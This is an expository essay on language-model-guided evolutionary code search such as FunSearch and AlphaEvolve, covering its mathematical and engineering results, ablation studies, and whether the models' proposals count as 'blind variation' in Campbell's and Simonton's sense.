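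The proof needs only simple geometry. Two spheres that touch the central one do not overlap if the lines from its centre to theirs are at least 60° apart. AlphaEvolve produced 593 points with whole-number coordinates, in which any two points are at least as far from each other as any point is from the centre. In the triangle formed by the centre and any two points, the side between those points is therefore the longest, or equal longest. The angle opposite the longest side of a triangle is always at least 60°, so placing a sphere in the direction of each point gives a valid arrangement. A computer can check the distances for all 175,528 pairs in exact arithmetic, so the proof does not depend on trusting the search that found the points.

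The improvements varied widely in size. A bound on a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets fell from 0.380927 to 0.380924. The side of the smallest known hexagon that holds 12 hexagons with sides of length 1 fell from 4 to 3.942, a visible change in the arrangement. Johann Schellhorn later noticed that AlphaEvolve had left its hexagon packings slightly asymmetric, and refined them. Georgiev and colleagues give this as an example of AlphaEvolve failing to find ideas that seem obvious to people.

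Other people soon improved on some of AlphaEvolve's results. One problem is to find how much larger the set of differences between two sets of whole numbers can be than the set of their sums, as measured by an exponent. The record was 1.1446 until AlphaEvolve raised it to 1.1479 with a set of 2,003 numbers and then to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265. Mathematicians then reached 1.1731 by returning to methods closer to the original human constructions.

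### Sixty-seven problems

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues followed up with a study of 67 problems, some solved and some open. They reported every problem they had tried, including those they had spent little time on. Most ask for the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity. A construction proves a bound in only one direction, so AlphaEvolve usually contributed to either the upper or the lower bound, but not both.

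Besides evolving search programs, Georgiev and colleagues tried a more ambitious approach they call *generalizer mode*. The evolved program must build a good construction for any size of the problem, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. To succeed, a program generally needs a rule that holds beyond a single case. They found that showing the model only the best solutions for small sizes helped, and this seemed to encourage simpler and more fundamental ideas.

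This approach worked well on *Kakeya sets*. In arithmetic modulo a prime number p, three-dimensional space has only p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a rule that gives sets of at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. When p is 13, the limit is 697 of the 2,197 points. The two main terms were already known, so AlphaEvolve improved only the smaller terms.

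Deep Think, a Google language model built for long reasoning, then derived a proof and an exact formula for the size, and AlphaProof, another Google system, turned the proof into one that a computer could check line by line. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve again found a construction close to the best in the literature, which the researchers had not given it. The proof for this construction involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

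A related problem concerns *Nikodym sets*. For every point in the space, a Nikodym set contains a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a promising construction from complicated surfaces. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and obtained a better construction than any previously known. As with the symmetric admissible sets that FunSearch found, a good part of the value of AlphaEvolve's construction was that people could read it.

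In two dimensions, mathematicians can construct Nikodym sets that leave out about q^1.5 of the q² points when q, the number of points on a line, is the square of a prime. Without help, AlphaEvolve found only sets that left out far fewer, on the order of q log q. The researchers then told it in one sentence that a set of the smaller size existed, but not how to build one. It quickly found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and eventually several that matched the known size. The evaluator was already scoring constructions by size, so the sentence must have changed what the language model tried.

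Other problems needed more substantial hints. In one, the goal is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. A set's score is the square of its size, divided by n, and the lowest known score was 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat this until the researchers gave it code for a classical family of such sets. It then reached 2.6390.

Running the search for longer also helped. In a quick run, AlphaEvolve raised the bound on a problem about functions from 0.8892 to 0.8962, where the measure cannot exceed 1. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient methods. After seeing this result, Georgiev and colleagues ran their experiment for longer. Within a few hours the search also found gradient methods, and it eventually reached 0.961.

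In one case, the researchers thought they knew exactly which inequalities of a certain type hold for the roots of polynomials, and they asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the others. The best polynomials it found ruled out fewer than expected. When the researchers inspected these, they realized they had overlooked the consequences of one of their conditions, that the roots must add up to zero. They proposed two stronger inequalities, which Tang later proved.

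On some problems, AlphaEvolve fell well short of known results. One problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running total of every second term, every third term and so on never goes beyond 2 in either direction. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 without guidance before progress slowed, and 380 when the researchers suggested sequences that follow a multiplication rule. On another problem, about sums and differences, it reached about 1.21 within a few hours. The known value of 1.2715 comes from a simple object in a high-dimensional space.

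AlphaEvolve also found no counterexamples to several famous conjectures, including those of Sidorenko and Crouzeix. This is weak evidence of how well the method works, because the conjectures may be true.

Some of the matches are also weak evidence of successful search, because the language model may have known the answer. On two classical inequalities, AlphaEvolve usually wrote down the correct function within two rounds. On a third, the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, the model did not seem to connect the score with the published work, and the search reached 1.5080, while the true constant is about 1.5675. The contrast suggests that some results described as "rediscovered the best known result" come from recall and others from search, and a count of matches cannot separate them.

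A high score can also mislead when the evaluator tests specific cases but the question is about the limit. In a problem about adding and multiplying elements of a finite set, AlphaEvolve's examples seemed to beat a long-standing exponent of 3/2. The evaluator had scored them correctly, but Georgiev and colleagues traced the advantage to the size of the examples, which used primes around a billion, and concluded that it would disappear for much larger primes.

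Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is suited to finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody has had time to find, because they require the right combination of standard ideas. It works best when the score changes smoothly, so that small improvements show up, and when one run covers a family of related problems, since a program that works for one is often a good start for the next. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They also suggest mathematicians could use it to sort problems by difficulty, labelling those it fails to solve "AlphaEvolve-hard".

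That view fits both their results and the history of cap sets, where the largest recent gain came from outside FunSearch's search space. But what AlphaEvolve can find depends on its language model, and the study used models from 2025.

### Faster code for Google's own models

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own software. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one heavily used operation on a specialized chip. A kernel that multiplies large matrices cuts them into tiles that fit the chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and many hardware details. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the tile size, and AlphaEvolve evolved a new one, using the kernel's measured running time as the score.

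The new rule made an important kernel 23% faster on average and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main family of language models, by 1%, which implies that the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of the training time. The work took days instead of the months engineers would have needed.

Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use, evolved the rule on half of them and tested it on the other half. They did this to avoid a rule that suited only the evaluator's own cases, as FunSearch's bin-packing rules did. The rule also could not produce wrong answers, because it chose only how to divide up the calculation.

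AlphaEvolve had more freedom with *attention*, the operation a language model uses to relate each part of a text to the others. It edited code that a compiler had already optimized and that engineers seldom touch. It made the attention kernel 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster. The evaluator compared every version with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

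The team also simplified a chip's arithmetic circuit by removing unnecessary bits, though other software used later in the design process found the same saving. An early version of the system produced a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres.

Gemini also proposes the programs in AlphaEvolve, so the kernel result sped up the training of the model that had helped find it. Novikov and colleagues describe these gains as moderate, with months between rounds of improvement.

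### New fields and new versions of the loop

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) describes the same loop as before. The customer supplies a description of the problem, a working program to start from and an evaluator, so moving to a new field means writing a new evaluator, not changing the search method.

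By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had been applied in a wide range of fields, according to an update from Novikov and colleagues. It improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On electricity grids, a neural network had found a workable way to route power in 14% of cases, and AlphaEvolve raised that to over 88%. It also designed quantum computer circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones and made a logistics company's routes 10.4% more efficient. In several of these cases, the improved program is a machine-learning model or the code that trains one. Scoring such a candidate can require training a neural network, which would have been impractical for the millions of samples FunSearch used.

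Some applications add steps to AlphaEvolve's loop. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Each new program must first compile, and only correct programs with top scores return to the population. This filter also discards any incorrect program that one more repair would make correct and very fast.

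The open system *CodeEvolve* shows how much the details of the loop can matter. It uses islands, can run on models with freely available weights, and outperformed both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with the same budget. Other work focuses on the people who run the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* presents an interactive interface for setting up and monitoring AlphaEvolve experiments, designed around the finding that users often discover what they want to ask only after seeing early results.

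Georgiev and colleagues instead changed the candidates, letting AlphaEvolve write programs that can call a language model while they run. They tried this on a function-guessing game and on logic puzzles. A model's judgement can therefore contribute both when the model writes the program and each time the program runs.

A larger change is to replace the proposer with a coding agent, a language model that can run programs and respond to the results. AlphaEvolve's model writes an edit without running it, so a misspelled variable wastes a round. An agent can test a draft, read the error message or the score, and revise the draft before submitting it. One round of the outer loop may then include dozens of tests and revisions. The population receives fewer broken programs, but its history shows less of how the search succeeded, because the agent has already discarded many of the failures.

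Evolutionary search is no longer the only way language models solve open mathematical problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists AlphaEvolve's results alongside those of OpenAI's general-purpose models, which have resolved many of Erdős's problems. OpenAI's Astra model has also proved that non-sofic groups exist, answering a long-standing question in algebra. Such a question requires a proof, whereas AlphaEvolve's evaluator scores constructions.

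## Are the model's proposals blind?

AlphaEvolve's record for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices came from a program that a language model had edited 15 times, mostly with familiar techniques for training neural networks. How far this counts as search without foresight depends on how well the model could predict which edits would help. If its edits were no better than random ones, the success came entirely from the evaluator's selection, but if the model tended to write helpful edits, some of the success came from knowledge that existed before the run.

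In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought, like every other process that produces new knowledge, works by *blind variation and selective retention*. People come up with ideas without knowing which will work, test them, and keep the ones that do.

### What counts as blind

Campbell never defined "blind" exactly, but Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, picks out two conditions from Campbell's paper. The variations must be "independent of the environmental conditions of the occasion of their occurrence". They must also be uncorrelated with the solution, so that a correct trial is no more likely than an incorrect one, and no more likely at one point in the series than at another.

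Neither condition requires randomness. A search is blind if no knowledge of what will succeed directs its choices. Suppose you have forgotten the code of a three-digit lock and try 000, 001, 002 and so on. The order is fixed, but the search is blind because nothing you know about the lock affects which number comes next. The numbers need not be equally likely. If you always begin with your birthday, and somebody else set the lock, your habit makes some numbers more likely without making the search any less blind. Campbell later tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", but few people adopted it.

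Dean Simonton, the psychologist who has defended the theory most often, turned blindness into a matter of degree. He describes each idea a person might have by three numbers between 0 and 1:

- p is the initial probability that the person will produce the idea.
- u is its utility, which is 1 if the idea turns out to work and 0 if it does not.
- v is how much the person already knows about that utility before testing.

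James Watson's work on DNA is an example of a middling v. According to Simonton's *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), Watson knew that one of four ways of pairing the bases had to be right, but not which one, so v was about 0.25 for each.

The sightedness of a single idea is s = puv. For a set of k ideas, Simonton takes the average:

S = (p₁u₁v₁ + p₂u₂v₂ + … + pₖuₖvₖ) / k

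The blindness of the set is then 1 − S. For example, if a program has three possible edits, A, B and C, and only A would raise the score, their utilities are 1, 0 and 0. The table compares four ways of choosing an edit.

| How the proposer chooses | Probabilities of A, B, C | v for A | s for A | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From habit | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
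| By an informed guess | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| With full knowledge | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The habit and the informed guess lead to the same edits equally often, and they differ only in v. Simonton defends this distinction with the example of a person who always calls heads and does well by luck, because the coin happens to be weighted towards heads.

In the last row, S is only a third even with full knowledge, because the probabilities add up to at most 1 and the formula then divides by the number of ideas. Simonton answers that a person who would only ever produce the one useful idea really has a set of one. But a real program has an enormous number of possible edits, so S would be close to 0 for a language model however much knowledge went into its proposals. The value for a single edit avoids this problem, as does the simpler definition that Simonton adopted by 2022,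 in which blindness depends on v alone. By that definition, the informed guess in the table is half blind.

Simonton also defines the creativity of an idea as (1 − p)u(1 − v), so creativity and sightedness trade off by definition. An idea can still have a moderate amount of both. A useful idea with p and v both at 0.5 scores 0.25 on each scale, which makes it partly guided and partly blind.

The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner rejects such mixtures. She starts from a definition in evolutionary biology, where a mutation is directed if it is more probable than the reverse mutation *because* it is fitter. She argues that direction can be stronger or weaker, but that a lack of direction has no degrees because it is only an absence. Simonton replies that people who are legally blind differ in how much they can see, and that the theory doesn't depend on an analogy with biological mutation. Alexander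 Bain had published a version of the theory four years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*.

The point about eyesight is weak because it relies on another meaning of "blind". But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that direction comes in degrees. On Kronfeldner's usage, a language model's edits would not be blind if past success influenced them even slightly. The interesting question would then be how strongly they were directed, which is also the question Simonton's scale raises.

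Gabora (2013) objects to the theory's account of selection. When a painter makes a series of sketches, as Picasso did for *Guernica*, each sketch changes the standard by which the painter judges the next, so the sketches never compete on equal terms the way members of one generation would. This objection has less force against evolutionary search on a computer, where the evaluator is usually fixed and scores from round 10 and round 1,000 are comparable. It does apply when AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for improvements to the best construction so far, because the same program may improve it a lot early in the run and not at all later.

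### Changing what the proposer can know

Researchers cannot directly measure v, the model's prior knowledge of whether an edit will work. They can count how often the model proposes an edit and use the evaluator to measure whether it works, but a habit that happens to work would produce the same data as an informed guess. They can, however, run an experiment that varies how much information the model has when it proposes edits. If its proposals are blind, the results should stay the same.

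FunSearch offers the best case that the model's proposals are blind. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that its language model does not use much context about the problem. Its prompts contained only two earlier functions, so the model had little opportunity to apply whatever it had learned about cap sets from mathematical papers. Larger models also brought no benefit, as one would expect if the search mainly needed a large supply of varied code.

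Even a proposer with little knowledge of a problem can have extensive knowledge of code. To test whether the language model was needed, Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced it with random mutations. Their program inserted a new variable at a random place in the parent function and computed its value by applying a random operation, such as a sum, a maximum or a square root, to existing variables or random constants. The program could also delete or change existing operations. The task was to find the full symmetric admissible set for length 15, which has 3,003 vectors.

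With Codey, FunSearch's usual model, two of five runs found the full set within 2.5 million programs. With StarCoder, a free model with 15 billion parameters, no run did, but the sets it found were still large enough to beat the previous bound on the growth rate of cap sets. With random mutations, every run stalled at least 240 vectors short of the full set, even after more than 50 million programs.

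That is strong evidence that the model's edits were better than random ones. But a set that is 240 vectors short still has 92% of the full number, and the researchers write that random mutation "exceeded our expectations". They credit the rest of FunSearch for this, including the skeleton and the evolutionary loop.

Two details of the test complicate the comparison. The researchers built some knowledge of the answer into the random mutations by adjusting them so that they could produce some of FunSearch's best programs, and kept having to add operations they had overlooked. The mutations also changed a function in small steps, whereas a language model can rewrite all of it at once. Some of the model's advantage may therefore come from making larger changes without breaking the program, which takes skill at writing code but no knowledge of which working function will score well.

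Novikov and colleagues ran a cleaner test on AlphaEvolve by removing the explicit context from its prompts while keeping the same language model, and therefore the same skill at writing code. Results became worse on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. Results on matrix multiplication also became worse when the team replaced the usual mixture of small and large models with a single small one. They did not try this second change on kissing numbers.

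The effect of context is hard to reconcile with Campbell's first condition. Blind proposals would not depend on the information about the problem in the prompt, and these proposals did. However, the context includes advice from people, so not all the added direction came from the model's own training. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of candidates instead of FunSearch's millions, which also suggests that its proposals are not blind. This evidence is weaker because AlphaEvolve's candidates often do a lot of searching themselves.

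### A genetic algorithm against a language model

Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues at IBM (2026) compared a language model with conventional evolution more directly. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, they searched for quantum error-correcting codes. Such a code spreads information over many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, so that the computer can repair errors in a few of them.

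A quantum error-correcting code uses n physical qubits to store k logical qubits, and its distance d is the smallest number of physical qubits that an error must affect to corrupt the stored information undetected. It is easy to increase k if d is allowed to fall, so the researchers combine the three numbers in a figure of merit, kd²/n. They compare codes with the "gross code", which stores 12 logical qubits in 144 physical ones with a distance of 12, giving a figure of merit of 12 × 12² / 144 = 12.

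Each code in the family searched comes from a grid size and a pair of short polynomials in x and y. As in AlphaEvolve, the candidates were programs. The search used OpenEvolve, in which language models edited Python programs that generate polynomial pairs for any grid. Over five campaigns, it ran for about 1,650 rounds, screened roughly 200,000 codes and cost about $400. It produced 465 distinct codes. Some of the 144-qubit codes match the gross code's figure of merit, but none exceeds it.

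To find out what the language model contributed, Cruz-Benito and colleagues tried other ways of searching the same eight grids. For each one, they added up the highest k found on each grid. They left distance out of this total because their usual method of estimating it had given values up to 12 times too high, whereas a computer can calculate k exactly.

| Method | Codes evaluated | Total of highest k |
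|---|---|---|
| Random polynomials | 8,000 | 172 |
| Random polynomials, larger budget | 80,000 | 299 |
| Starting program, unedited | 21,962 | 276 |
| Genetic algorithm on exponents | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm on programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language model, campaign 1 | 213,216 | 704 |
| Language models, campaign 2 | 15,690 | 464 |
| Language models, campaign 3 | 49,699 | 704 |

One genetic algorithm changed the exponents in the polynomials directly. The other edited the same kind of program as the language model did, but mechanically, by altering numbers and loop limits and by duplicating, removing, combining or reordering blocks of code. It beat the language model by 47% on this measure, with about a fifteenth as many evaluations.

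The codes it found were useless, though. Across its five runs, the algorithm reached the theoretical maximum for k on every grid, but the distance was never more than 2, which is too small to correct even a single error. It had reached the goal set by its score, which did not reward distance.

The genetic algorithm on exponents also got most of its total from such codes. On two grids where the language model's programs had found nothing, it found codes with distances from 4 to 6, but their figure of merit was at most 4. The language model's best figure of merit was 12, but that code is two separate copies of the gross code, so it offers no advantage over using the gross code twice. Without that code, the model's best was 8, twice the genetic algorithm's.

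Cruz-Benito and colleagues say these results are consistent with a difference in kind between the model's edits and mechanical ones, but they warn against concluding more. The budgets were unequal, at 213,000 evaluations against 14,000. They also gave feedback about distance to the language model but not to the genetic algorithm on programs, although in the first three campaigns that feedback came from the faulty estimates.

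Some of the language model's advantage in quality may also come from the starting program. The researchers wrote this program, which was about 300 lines long and included a pattern in which x and y swap roles between the two polynomials. In the first three campaigns, every code with a distance of 6 or more had that pattern.

Three edits from the ancestry of campaign 1's best program show in more detail what the model was doing. The first widened the range of exponents and favoured those that share no factor with the grid size, which raised the score by 22%. The second concentrated on the proportions found in one good code, and the score fell by 4%. The third was based on the observation that the code with the highest k kept the two variables apart. It added a strategy that uses only y in one polynomial and only x in the other, and the score rose by 40%.

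The last edit is as clear an example of a sighted proposal as these experiments offer, since the model generalized from a result it had seen and the generalization was correct. The second edit rested on similar reasoning and failed, so v was well below 1 in both cases. The successful edit also led towards a family of codes mathematicians already knew, all of which turned out to have a distance of only 2 or 4. The model had good evidence that the edit would raise the score, but no evidence that it would produce a useful code.

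The campaigns also add to the mixed evidence on whether stronger models help. Campaign 1 used one cheap, fast model with a population of 100. Campaign 2 used three stronger models with the same population size, but contributed no codes of its own. The same three models did better in campaign 3, which had a population of 1,000. A model's knowledge does not seem to help much if the population is too small to preserve a variety of programs for the model to work on.

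### Predictions on paper

A language model can also state its expectations before a test, but this does not necessarily give the search more foresight. Smith's scientific agent stated its expectations before every change, yet most versions of its loop did no better than independent sampling.

The version with the highest score, both overall and relative to the amount of text it used, followed almost none of this procedure. Its prompt contained only the problem, the required form of the program and the last attempt. On a separate set of genetic data, the best program from any loop and the best independent sample scored within 0.002 of each other.

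The predictions could still have been correct despite these results, because a correct prediction doesn't help if the model would have written the same program without it. According to Smith, training had already made the proposals partly sighted, and writing out the reasons didn't make them any more sighted.

A small complication is that the agent could search the web, and did so 3 to 14 times per run, mostly to find known DNA patterns and descriptions of standard algorithms. When the model sampled programs independently, it searched much less, about once for every five programs, and the results were just as good. The model had apparently already learned most of what it needed for this task.

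### Foresight as stored trial and error

Some people objected that experts do not guess blindly. Campbell replied that expertise is a shortcut that stores the results of earlier blind trials by the expert, other people or natural selection, so what looks like foresight would be the memory of past search.

Simonton makes the same point when he writes that "the end result of creativity is to enhance sightedness", and his numbers can express it. When someone tests an idea nobody has tried, v starts near 0. After the test, v is 1, because the person now knows whether the idea works. If it does, the person will also think of it sooner next time, so p rises too.

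A language model trained on human code seems to fit this description well. One edit to AlphaEvolve's matrix program replaced the optimizer with a variant that pulls numbers towards zero. Researchers had devised that variant for training neural networks, tested it, and kept using it because it worked. Their code then became part of language models' training data. When AlphaEvolve's model proposed the change, it could draw on the results of other people's experiments.

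Such knowledge can both make the search sighted and move the blind search into the past, because sightedness is relative to a starting point. The edit was partly sighted relative to the start of the run, since earlier experience had made a helpful change more likely. But if we start from the beginning of research on neural networks, much of the trial and error simply happened before the run. If Campbell is right, that earlier trial and error explains how the edit came to be partly sighted.

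But Campbell's claim is stronger than this, because it traces *all* such knowledge back to blind trials. That makes it hard to test. If a programmer derives a method from theory, a defender can reply that the theory came from trials, or that the programmer tried out ideas mentally and discarded the bad ones. A defender can say the same about any example of foresight, so no example could count against the claim.

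The way language models learn also counts against the claim. During training, the computer calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error in predicting the next piece of text, and moves it that way. It does not change the weights at random and keep the changes that help. The programmers whose code the model learns from may have searched blindly, but the process that transfers their knowledge to the model is directed at every step.

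Inherited knowledge also helps only as far as the new problem resembles the old ones. The optimizer had worked well on neural networks, but nobody could be sure that it would help with the tables of numbers behind matrix multiplication. Inherited knowledge made the edit worth trying, and the evaluator still had to test it. If that knowledge had been enough to settle such questions, one proposal would have sufficed. FunSearch found its 512-element cap set in only 4 of 140 runs, which suggests that its model's training provided very little advance information about which functions would lead there.

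A search can add to this inheritance as it runs. In *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026), a language model labels every program with the ideas it uses, arranged from general to specific. The system divides the programs into high and low scorers and estimates how common each combination of ideas is in each group. It is then more likely to choose parents whose ideas are much more common among the high scorers.

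Suppose a combination of ideas appears in 30% of the good programs and 10% of the bad ones. A program with that combination gets a weight of 3, while one whose ideas are three times as common among the bad programs gets a weight of 1/3. The first is therefore nine times as likely to become a parent, even if both have the same score. On a set of problems that included circle packing, this method improved faster and reached higher scores than choosing the best program, one of the best five or a random one.

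Campbell thought people had turned the results of past trials into a guide for new ones over generations, and the system in effect does the same within one run. This helped, which is further evidence that the model's training had not already supplied the same guidance.

Leleu and colleagues found that most of the gain came from learning which ideas to avoid. Simonton's measure doesn't directly count this, since s is 0 for any idea that doesn't work, however well the proposer knows that it won't. Simonton regards such knowledge as trivial for explaining creativity, but it saves money in a search where every test costs money. Language models may also lack this knowledge more than any other, because programmers tend to publish the code that worked and delete the rest.

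## What selection adds to repeated guessing

Even a blind proposer can reach a distant goal if the search keeps each partial success and builds on it. The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters including spaces, and each could be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28, or about 10^40, possible strings. A computer typing ten million random strings a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than 10^25 of them.

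Dawkins wrote a program that started from one random string and copied it repeatedly with occasional errors. It kept the copy that matched the target line in the most places and made the next copies from that one. One run produced the whole line in 43 generations. Even a program that changes one random character at a time and undoes every change that loses a match needs only about 3,000 tries on average.

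Typing fresh strings and keeping the best is independent sampling, while Dawkins's program uses cumulative selection. Dawkins warned that the example is misleading because the program compares every copy with a finished target, which natural selection does not have. AlphaEvolve's evaluator also measures how good an answer is without comparing it to a finished one. Dawkins's example is also unusually easy, because each correct character raises the score whatever the other 27 are.

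Suppose a program needs five improvements, and each appears in one of every 100 proposals. Independent sampling has to produce all five in the same proposal, which takes about 100^5, or 10 billion, tries. Cumulative selection can find them one after another at about 100 tries each, or about 500 in total. (If the improvements can come in any order, it needs only about 230, because early tries can find any of several.) For k improvements that each have a chance p of appearing, independent sampling takes about (1/p)^k tries and cumulative selection takes about k/p.

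The figure of 500 depends on each improvement raising the score by itself. Suppose two of the five lower the score unless both are present. A search that accepts only higher scores has to find that pair in a single proposal, which takes about 10,000 tries and raises the total to about 10,300. Such a pair creates a small valley, where every route to a better score first passes through worse or equal ones.

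### Switching evolution off

The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve teams each measured the effect of cumulative selection by removing it while keeping the language model and the evaluator. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested FunSearch on the task where random mutations had stalled, which was to find the full symmetric admissible set for length 15. Without evolution, every prompt contained only the starting function, and the team took the best of all the programs generated. None of five runs found the full set this way, while two of five runs of the complete system did.

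A difference of two successes is weak evidence. If evolution made no difference and two of the ten runs happened to succeed, both would be runs of the complete system 22% of the time. The average size of the largest set is better evidence, and the complete system also did better on that measure. Romera-Paredes and colleagues single out evolution and the skeleton as particularly critical. Two smaller changes did less damage. Runs with a single island found large sets but never the full one. One run in five still found it when each prompt contained one parent instead of two.

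Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve without evolution by giving it the same starting program in every round, so no edit could build on another. With the same amount of computing, results were worse on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. The program behind the 48-multiplication method had gone through 15 edits, and without evolution a single reply would have had to achieve the same effect as all 15. Novikov and colleagues report only an average over their targets, so we cannot tell how close the search came to 48 without evolution.

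Both tests agree with the arithmetic, but the developers ran them on problems where they already knew that evolution worked.

### Doing without selection

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared an evolutionary system with two much simpler methods, independent sampling and what they call sequential conditioned sampling. In the second, the model writes a batch of programs, then writes another batch after seeing a random selection of those that ran without errors. This method builds on earlier programs but does not favour those with high scores, because it uses scores only to choose the best program at the end.

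One comparison used nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper and gave each method $20 per problem. AlphaEvolve is not open to outside testing of this kind, so the comparison used the open system ShinkaEvolve instead, and one of that system's developers helped with the runs. ShinkaEvolve completed 500 to 800 rounds for $20. All the methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little advice about the problems.

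Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. All three methods reached the same value on two problems, and the table shows five of the other seven. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Higher values are better in every row except Erdős's minimum overlap problem.

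| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

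These results cast doubt on the idea that selection explains the success of such systems. ShinkaEvolve has islands, an archive and rules for choosing good parents, but it did no better overall than a method that chose parents at random. The comparison is weakened, though, because ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem due to the cost. It also divided its budget among three models of different strengths, while the simple methods used only the strongest.

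The kissing number results are weaker evidence about selection than they seem. All three methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve's 593, but a lack of selection cannot explain the gap, because ShinkaEvolve selects by score and did worst of the three. AlphaEvolve had more expert advice and probably a much larger budget. Gideoni and colleagues also observe that language models tend to write an arrangement of spheres from scratch instead of extending a known one. AlphaEvolve's programs often started from the best construction so far, so progress could accumulate over many rounds.

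In other fields, the advantage of the simple methods depended on the task. On ten optimization problems from programming contests, with only 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six, while independent sampling did so on only two. Showing the model earlier programs evidently helped in these competitions, even without selecting the good ones.

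Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the formulation of a problem and the hints in the prompt matter more than the search method. They expect this to hold for much larger budgets, and cite later work in which a very simple loop did about as well as AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

### Keeping only the best program

Sequential sampling keeps earlier programs but does not select them by score. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) instead uses a form of hill climbing that stores only one program and selects strictly by score. In each round, a language model writes 512 independent edits of the stored program (64 in another version), and only the best edit can replace it.

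On circle packing, a small open model reached a sum of radii of 2.635983, slightly more than AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. It took 14 rounds, or about 7,200 programs, and less than five hours on eight high-end chips. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, another small model reached 0.380898 after 70 rounds, compared with 0.380923 for AlphaEvolve.

The method did much worse on sums and differences of sets, where it reached 1.1095 compared with AlphaEvolve's 1.1584. The set containing only 0 and 1 already scores 1, so the method achieved only 69% of AlphaEvolve's improvement over that baseline, although Beck and colleagues describe its score as about 96% of AlphaEvolve's. The search found its best set in the second round, so later rounds of selection added nothing. The starting program looked only at whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets are spread over a far wider range, possibly into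 the millions, and selection cannot build on changes that the proposer never makes.

Beck and colleagues also had the same models write the same number of edits to the original program, never moving on to a better one. This comparison isolates the effect of cumulative selection, because the two methods differ only in which program the model edits. Over three runs per method, Hill Sampling did better on circle packing and on Erdős's problem. On sums and differences of sets, the two methods did not differ significantly and had the same best score.

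On Erdős's problem, the researchers then tried adding back parts of the more elaborate systems. They stored several top programs, added random or dissimilar ones, split the population into groups, and showed the model several programs at once. All of these changes lowered the score.

A much larger study supports the view that a population adds little. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, compared 30 ways of organizing the search, using four models, three mathematical problems and 3.1 million generated programs. Their baseline was again hill climbing from the best program so far. Full imitations of OpenEvolve, with islands and an archive, ranked last. The top-ranked version usually edited the best program, but one time in five it edited a program chosen at random from the whole history. Its lead over the baseline would be unusual if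 it were the only version tested, but the best of 30 equally good versions would often look that strong by luck.

By contrast, none of FunSearch's test runs with a single island found the full set. The results may be compatible, because a population is supposed to help when the best program is a dead end, and that is more likely to matter in a search through millions of programs than in one that reaches its best result within 14 rounds.

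### Restarts or one long run

A fixed compute budget can go to one long run or several short ones. A long run can accumulate more steps, while several short runs give more chances to start in a promising direction. Independent sampling is the extreme case of short runs, in which each run produces only one program.

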